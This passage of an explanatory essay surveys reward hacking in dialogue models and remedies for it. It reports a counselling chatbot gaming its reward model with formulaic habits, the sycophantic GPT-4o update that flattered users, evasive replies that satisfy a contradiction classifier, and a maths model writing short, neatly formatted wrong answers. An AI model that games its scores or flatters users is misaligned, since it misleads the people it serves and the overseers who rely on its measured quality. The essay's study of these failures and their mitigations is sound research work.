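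The replies became longer and more formulaic during training. Almost none began with "Okay" at the start, but about 60% did by the end. Many restated at length what the patient had said, stacked several questions together, or ended by offering a choice of two topics. On MindEval, the rating for natural, unrepetitive communication fell the most, from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 towards the end.

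One reply went further and misread the conversation. A patient said that his wife had made him smile that day, and that he had met her for ice cream after her dentist's appointment. The counsellor called this a fond memory and asked what she had been like "on that first date", though the patient had not mentioned a first date.

Most of the stylistic habits are harmless in a single reply, and none is a contradiction. Opening one reply with "Okay", for example, is normal. The problem appears only across many replies, so a classifier that scores one reply at a time can't detect it.

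### Penalties that change during training

The researchers' remedy was to look for such habits while training was still going on. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent replies along with their scores and looked for flaws in the ones that the reward model had scored above average. If it found the same flaw in replies to at least two different conversations, it wrote a short description of it. A smaller model then checked every new reply against all the current descriptions, and the reward became

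reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Suppose one reply scores 1.6 but opens with filler and stacks two questions, while another scores 1.0 and has neither fault. Penalties lower the first score to 0.6 and leave the second at 1.0, so training favours the second reply. The system dropped a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggered it.

The counselling run produced 20 penalties. The share of replies starting with "Okay" grew as it had before until a penalty that covered it took effect. By the end, replies triggered fewer than two of the penalties on average, compared with more than four for the model trained without them. The MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and fell slightly to 3.80 by the end, which was still higher than the other model's best score.

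A second check was supposed to remove duplicates from the list of 20 penalties, but at least four are for explaining too much of the psychology behind a suggestion. A reply could therefore lose points several times for one such explanation.

Another weakness in the evidence is that language models did all the judging. The model that wrote the penalties was also the MindEval judge, so it might have favoured replies that avoided the features it had chosen to penalise. The researchers had two other models rate the same conversations, and both sets of ratings showed the same pattern, but they report no ratings by patients or psychologists. The counselling data and the reward model are private, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the work. A second experiment, on creative writing, used a public dataset and a public reward model. Without penalties, the benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8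 out of 100, and almost every story came to include the word "galactic". With penalties, the score finished at 60.5.

### Two fixes that didn't work

The "Okay" habit may come from scoring replies one at a time. If the reward model were also given the last three replies, and they too began with "Okay", it might give the fourth a lower score. Baldo and colleagues tested this by having the counsellor write up to four replies in a row to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context, and the reward was the average of these scores.

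The MindEval score still rose and then fell. Some of the penalties the system discovered in this setting matched earlier ones, including those for stacked questions and menus of options. A reward model given the conversation history can penalise repetition only if its training examples taught it to. Averaging also makes the signal less precise, because every reply in a conversation receives the same credit.

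The researchers then tried to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new training pairs, each matching a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties with another reply to the same conversation that triggered at least one. Retraining left the reward model's accuracy on the test set practically unchanged, at 78.6%. When a counsellor was trained against the new version, its reward again rose while its benchmark score fell, though its faults were mostly different.

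The new pairs could teach the reward model only about faults that someone had already found. They may also have preserved other faults, because the researchers picked the good examples partly by their high scores from the old reward model.

This evidence is about preference reward models, which can reward a habit such as restating the patient's words. A contradiction detector wouldn't reward the habit, only leave it unpenalised, so the chatbot should have a weaker incentive to adopt it, mainly to avoid riskier replies. I would still take the failure of retraining seriously. Adding evasive replies to a coherence classifier's training data as bad examples would probably lower the scores of those particular replies, but the chatbot might find others.

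### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its replies favored pleasing users over honesty or good sense. It flattered people, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

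OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable replies. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before release, automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking future releases over such concerns, even when the measurements look good.

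This is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the effects of the other changes, such as changes to the model's memory of past conversations. The case also differs from a chatbot fooling a classifier with nonsense, because many users apparently did like the replies, at least in the moment. Their approval turned out to be a poor guide to what was good for them.

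As far as OpenAI's account shows, no coherence classifier was involved, but agreeing with the user is one of the easiest ways to satisfy one. A contradiction detector could catch a chatbot that advised against a plan and then praised it two turns later. If the chatbot praised the plan from the start, the detector would find no contradiction, and rewarding consistency would then encourage the chatbot to praise the plan again.

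The episode is also relevant to developers who want to add a coherence score to rewards they already use. Suppose the existing reward takes two points off a reply for endorsing a bad plan, and the coherence score adds half a point because the reply agrees with everything said so far. With equal weights, the reply loses 1.5 points overall. If the coherence score counts five times as much, the reply gains half a point, even though its two unweighted scores are the same.

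## What limits the gaming, and at what cost?

A developer whose chatbot is gaming its coherence score can optimise the score less, distrust high scores for unusual replies, add other scores, or stop using the classifier to search for replies. Each approach has a drawback, and researchers have tested only some of them on conversation.

### Optimising less

The least demanding remedy is to choose from fewer drafts. This saves computation and may lose little quality, because most of the gain comes from the early drafts. On the illustrative curve for Gao's formula, 20 drafts brought 92% of the highest possible gain. But a low cap leaves fewer chances of finding a good draft in a difficult context.

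*Soft best-of-n* keeps all the drafts but doesn't always send the one with the top score. If sᵢ is the classifier's score for draft i, the program picks that draft with probability

exp(λsᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(λsⱼ)

With λ = 0, all drafts are equally likely to be chosen. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The formula above follows Khalaf and colleagues. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which proposed the method, uses λ in the opposite sense, so small values give strict selection. The table applies the formula to three drafts from the tomato conversation.

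| Draft | Classifier score | Chance of being sent, λ = 5 (%) | Chance of being sent, λ = 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bake a tart, I make one every Sunday" | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| "Stuff them with rice and herbs" | 0.90 | 38.7 | 1.1 |
| "That's interesting, tell me more" | 0.99 | 60.7 | 98.9 |

At λ = 5, the contradictory reply is almost never chosen, and the good reply still has a fair chance. At λ = 50, the evasive reply is nearly always chosen, as it would be under best-of-n. No value of λ makes the good reply more likely than the evasive one, because the method never reverses the classifier's ranking.

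Soft best-of-n helps more when evasive drafts are rare. Suppose 19 of 20 drafts are good replies that score 0.90 and the other is the evasive one. Best-of-n always sends the evasive reply, while soft best-of-n sends it 7.6% of the time with λ = 5 and 83% of the time with λ = 50.

As the number of drafts increases, soft best-of-n approaches the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β, where λ = 1/β. The weight of 0.2 that Cui and colleagues used is therefore equivalent to λ = 5, if the reward is a probability. A developer can try several values of λ in an afternoon, but each new β requires another training run.

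The best independent test comes from the robot-control experiments in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, where a flawed simulator scored 75 candidate actions at a time. Soft selection raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% with one kind of flaw, from 47.8% to 52.2% with another, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with a third. Each result is the best of four settings tried on the same tasks, and the best setting differed for each flaw. The largest gain is only about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the 600 episodes per setting as independent, so the benefit is modest at most.

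Khalaf and colleagues also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which has a single setting, μ. The program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many drafts and sends the highest-scoring one. If scores are expressed as percentiles, the resulting policy is at most 0.007 nats further from the original chatbot than the ideal policy with the same average score. However, the workload is less predictable. With μ = 19, the average is 20 drafts, but the number for any one reply would usually fall between 11 and 29. The method can also over-optimise if μ is too high, as best-of-n can if n is too high.

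### Finding the right strength

Khalaf and colleagues wrote an algorithm called *HedgeTune* to choose n, λ or μ. It needs a set of replies that have both a classifier score and a trusted rating of their true quality. The algorithm converts the classifier scores to percentiles. If q(u) is the average quality of replies at percentile u, written as a fraction, the average quality under best-of-n is

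∫ q(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

At the best n, a slight increase makes no difference to quality, so the derivative is zero:

∫ q(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

HedgeTune solves this equation numerically and rounds n to a whole number. The factor 1 + n log u is negative for low percentiles and turns positive at u = e^(−1/n), which is about the 95th percentile for 20 drafts. Generating more than 20 drafts therefore helps only if replies above that percentile are better, on a suitably weighted average, than those below it. For soft best-of-n, the matching condition is that quality and percentile are uncorrelated among the replies it sends.

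The main cost is the trusted ratings. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from an LLM judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use, but then the setting is only as good as that judge or model. Human ratings would be safer for coherence, but random sampling is inefficient. Only about 50 of 1,000 rated replies would be above the 95th percentile, the range that matters for deciding whether to generate a 21st draft, so a developer should rate extra replies from the top of the ranking. The developer should also check the quality on both sides of the solution, because the derivative is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

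In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 replies to a single summarisation prompt and made the proxy score misleading only for the top 5%. From about 50 drafts upward, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. In a more realistic test, they used small reward models trained on noisy labels to choose replies to general instructions. Tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak quality and avoided the decline after it. When a reward model's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the reward model. Neither test covered multi-turn conversation.

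### Distrusting unusual replies

A classifier is least reliable on replies unlike those it learned from. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of such replies. Their method, *caution*, adds a small neural network, the predictor, to a frozen reward model. As the reward model reads a reply, one of its inner layers produces a vector T. The researchers train the predictor to produce a matching vector P for ordinary replies from the language model. On an unusual reply the predictor tends to be wrong, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

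cautious score = score − w × ‖P − T‖²

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. The program then sends the draft with the highest cautious score.

The researchers tested caution on reasoning problems, with up to 512 drafts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the predictor only on replies to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy at the best number of drafts and at 512.

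| Drafts ranked by | GSM8K (%), best → 512 drafts | MATH-500 (%), best → 512 drafts | BIG-Bench Hard (%), best → 512 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K and also raised the peak. On the two harder sets, where the reward model was inaccurate, using the penalty alone to choose the most typical draft worked better than using the reward model at all.

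Training the predictor takes prompts and the model's own replies but no quality labels, and the penalty takes about as much computation as the original score. The predictor shouldn't match the vectors too closely, because a larger one that matched them more closely was worse at recognising unusual replies.

Yu and colleagues didn't test caution on dialogue, and I expect mixed results there. It should penalize the string of exclamation marks and swear words that wrongly scored well on the ATT metric, since a chatbot rarely writes that way. But "That's interesting, tell me more" is an ordinary chatbot reply, so its penalty would be small. A good reply that mentions an unusual recipe might even get a larger one.

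### Asking several classifiers

Another sign of an unreliable score is that similar models disagree about it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores:

- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus a multiple of the variance, so that disagreement counts against a reply

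Suppose three classifiers give one draft scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and all give another 0.6. The first draft has the higher average, 0.67 against 0.60, but the second has the higher minimum. Ranking drafts by their lowest score is safer if the two high scores are mistakes, but worse if the low score is the mistake.

The experiments, like Gao's, used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between annotators, best-of-n with the average score still over-optimised. With the other two methods, quality didn't fall even with 12,500 drafts, and the final score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. With PPO, these methods reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced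 quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each, so they could compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members didn't. When best-of-n was used for summaries, automatic evaluation rated the selected summary above the original model's output in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared a pretrained model, and 90% with an ensemble that didn't.

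The tests also included dialogue, where the task was to write a helpful assistant's next reply. Ensembles again did better than single reward models, according to a separate LLM judge. But after reinforcement learning, about half of the replies contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Most members of the ensemble rewarded lists, so combining their scores didn't fix the problem.

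Another of their experiments used a reward much closer to a contradiction detector, an NLI model that scored whether a summary was factually consistent with the source. Training against it quickly made summaries shorter and less likely to contain numbers. Every NLI model in the ensemble had this effect, and combining them helped little. This is the best evidence I have seen that rewarding the absence of contradiction teaches a model to say less, although it comes from summarisation rather than dialogue.

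The mathematics of averaging explains both the benefit and the failure. If k classifiers have errors with variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Averaging five classifiers with independent errors reduces the variance of the error to 20% of a single classifier's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and no number of classifiers can bring it below 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that improvements in the proxy reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close, and derives how quickly averaging reduces the distance between them.

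Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the verdicts of four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families on answers to GSM8K problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the average verdict kept rising while accuracy fell.

Scoring with five classifiers takes about five times as much computation as scoring with one. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as one shared model with several output layers, or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. These designs usually share a pretrained model, so they lose some of the diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful. For a coherence classifier, the training labels are a bigger problem. Five detectors trained on DECODE would probably all give "That's interesting,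 tell me more" a score near 1, and that score would be correct for the task they were trained on.

### Adding other scores

The obvious response is to add separate scores for qualities the contradiction detector doesn't measure, such as how informative a reply is and how well it avoids repetition. Here are invented scores for the three drafts.

| Draft | Coherence | Informativeness | Non-repetition | Total |
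|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bake a tart, I make one every Sunday" | 0.04 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| "Stuff them with rice and herbs" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 2.80 |
| "That's interesting, tell me more" | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.99 |

The good reply now has the highest total by a clear margin. But the contradictory reply and the evasive one tie, although their faults are opposite. If the chatbot rarely writes anything like the good reply, training will not favor an honest attempt to answer over an evasive reply.

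Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, observed this problem in mathematics. They rewarded a model equally for the right answer, the right format and keeping to a length limit. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the reward for right answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers. Each reward measured something useful, but two were much easier to earn than the third. In dialogue, avoiding contradiction and repetition is probably easier than being informative, so the same could happen.

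Their remedy changes the weights during training, giving more weight to a reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates a lot or has stopped improving. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy averaged over three mathematics benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% with changing weights. But the model did worse on the easier goals with changing weights, and format compliance was 70.2%, compared with 94.4% with fixed weights. With a second model, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 18.6% and format compliance barely changed. The researchers also report improvements for answers with citations and for open-ended instructions, but they didn't test coherence in long conversations.

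Better fixed weights don't solve the problem in general. In the robotics experiments, fitting the weights for safety and task progress to trusted scores helped a lot on one group of tasks. But across 57 tasks not used for fitting, safe completion hardly changed with one kind of simulator flaw and fell with another.

A developer could avoid trade-offs by discarding every draft the detector flags and sending the most informative of the rest. The program in the robotics study did the equivalent, keeping only actions with no predicted safety violation and choosing the one that made the most progress. At the same decision points, it chose 95 unsafe actions with 5 candidates and 161 with 75, because more candidates included more actions that made good progress but were unsafe in a way the simulator missed. A chatbot that filters first could likewise send more undetected contradictions as the number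 of drafts grows, because confident, specific claims are informative.

Extra scores also need their own training data, and they may only replace one way of gaming the reward with another, as the length-based reward did in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. Baldo and colleagues' evolving penalties worked better, but they need a large language model to monitor training.

### Learning from labelled contradictions

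A chatbot can also learn directly from labelled contradictions, without a classifier scoring its replies, so it can't discover new replies that a classifier overrates. Unlikelihood training does this by lowering the probability of the contradictions word by word.

Li and colleagues trained a chatbot on the contradictory pairs in Dialogue NLI while continuing standard training on the other pairs. They then tested whether it assigned a higher probability to a neutral continuation of a conversation than to a contradictory one. Before the extra training, it did so in only 36.8% of cases, which is below chance, probably because contradictions tend to repeat words from the conversation. Afterwards it did so in 69.8%. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose from 11.4 to 11.8, so general language modelling became only slightly worse.

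The experiment used dialogue, but the training and test contradictions came from the same dataset. The researchers had people evaluate their methods for reducing repetition and overused words, but not the contradiction penalty. The penalty also applies to every word of a contradictory reply, even though only "three" may be wrong in "I have three sons".

Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reward or penalise whole replies instead. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the chatbot learns from a fixed set of replies and never generates its own during training. The researchers matched Dialogue NLI's labels to conversations in Persona-Chat, which gave them about 42,000 replies. A reply that agreed with a persona sentence had a reward of +1, and one that contradicted it had −1. Training changes the parameters in proportion to

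w × reward × ∇ log p(reply | context)

The weight w is needed because people wrote the replies, not the chatbot. The study compared two ways of setting it. In *GOLD*, an existing method, w is the probability that the chatbot currently gives the reply's words, so improbable replies have little influence. In *VaRMI*, the study's own method, w is 1 for consistent replies, so they always count in full. For contradictory replies, w is the chatbot's probability, so the penalty falls mainly on contradictions the chatbot might produce.

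They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 with each method. Thirty people chatted with each version for at least seven turns, then rated it from 1 to 5. In a separate test, each version ranked 31 possible replies.

| Version | Conversation quality | Consistency with persona | Contradiction ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.67 | 30.6 |
| GOLD | 2.77 | 4.30 | 19.9 |
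| VaRMI | 3.33 | 3.97 | 20.3 |

GOLD made the chatbot the most consistent and the least pleasant to talk to. Several users complained that it ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona. So training on fixed data doesn't prevent a chatbot from satisfying a narrow reward while making the conversation worse. It limits the chatbot to what it can learn from the examples, and half of what it learned here was that mentioning the persona is good.

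VaRMI improved both ratings, but the gains were statistically significant only after a correction for strict and lenient raters. A version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and an NLI classifier in the reward ranked a contradiction first in 31.2% of cases, no better than the original. The researchers implemented this competing method themselves, so the result is weak evidence against classifier rewards in general.

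Offline training took about 36 hours per version on two graphics processors. The need for data is a bigger drawback, because the chatbot can't generate new examples as it improves, so someone has to collect or synthesise more. The labels also cover only agreement with a persona, so they wouldn't teach the chatbot to remember, for example, that the user is vegetarian.

### Practising on flawed conversations

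*Hierarchical sampling*, the method that Cui and colleagues developed before turning to rewards and reranking, needs no contradiction labels at all. It gives the chatbot practice at replying when its own words are part of the context. For each training example, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose one utterance in the human-written context at random, with a preference for early ones. The first has a 20% chance, the second 16%, the third 12.8%, and so on.
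2. Have the chatbot write its own version of that utterance from the turns before it. It either starts from nothing or continues from the first few words of the original.
3. Put the chatbot's version into the context in place of the original.
4. Train the chatbot in the standard way to predict the real human reply that follows.

Generating an utterance from scratch produces the kind of mistakes the chatbot makes in use. Keeping the first few words of the original makes the new utterance closer to it in meaning, so the human reply is more likely to fit. The full method combines both approaches.

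| Training | Coherence rate, turn 5 (%) | Coherence rate, turn 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 21.9 |
| Whole utterance rewritten | 71.6 | 35.6 |
| First few words kept | 64.0 | 29.1 |
| Both | 72.3 | 33.0 |

These rates come from the contradiction classifier, which was not used in training, but human annotators also found an improvement. They held 50 conversations with each version and scored them from 0 to 2. Average coherence rose from 0.63 with standard training to 1.32 with the full method, the score for avoiding repetition rose from 0.96 to 1.53, and fluency stayed at about 1.9. (The paper's text gives 0.96 and 1.53 as the coherence scores, but its table lists them under non-repetition.) If the chatbot had only become more evasive, it would probably have repeated itself more, although nobody rated how informative its replies were.

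The researchers describe training as "0.6 times slower", which presumably means that it took about 60% longer. Replies take no longer to generate, because the chatbot writes a single draft and needs no classifier, so hierarchical sampling takes much less computation per reply than choosing among 20 drafts.

This method is limited because training replaces only one utterance at a time, while a real conversation can contain many of the chatbot's mistakes. The human reply may also no longer fit the altered context. For example, if the chatbot's version of an early turn says it bakes every Sunday and the later human reply says "I've never baked", training teaches the chatbot to contradict itself.

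*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) examines the same mismatch in a newer setting. It builds on a result from imitation learning, where a model learns by copying an expert. If the model practises only on the expert's own situations, its total error can grow with the square of the number of steps, so a conversation ten times as long could have 100 times the error in the worst case. If an expert also corrects the model in situations it creates for itself, the growth can be linear, which would reduce that worst case to 10 times. Hierarchical sampling provides only part of this correction, because the human reply stays the same whatever the chatbot wrote earlier.

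Reinforcement learning over whole conversations lets the chatbot practise in contexts that include its own earlier replies, but it needs a score for each reply. The counselling model that Baldo and colleagues trained this way still gamed its score.
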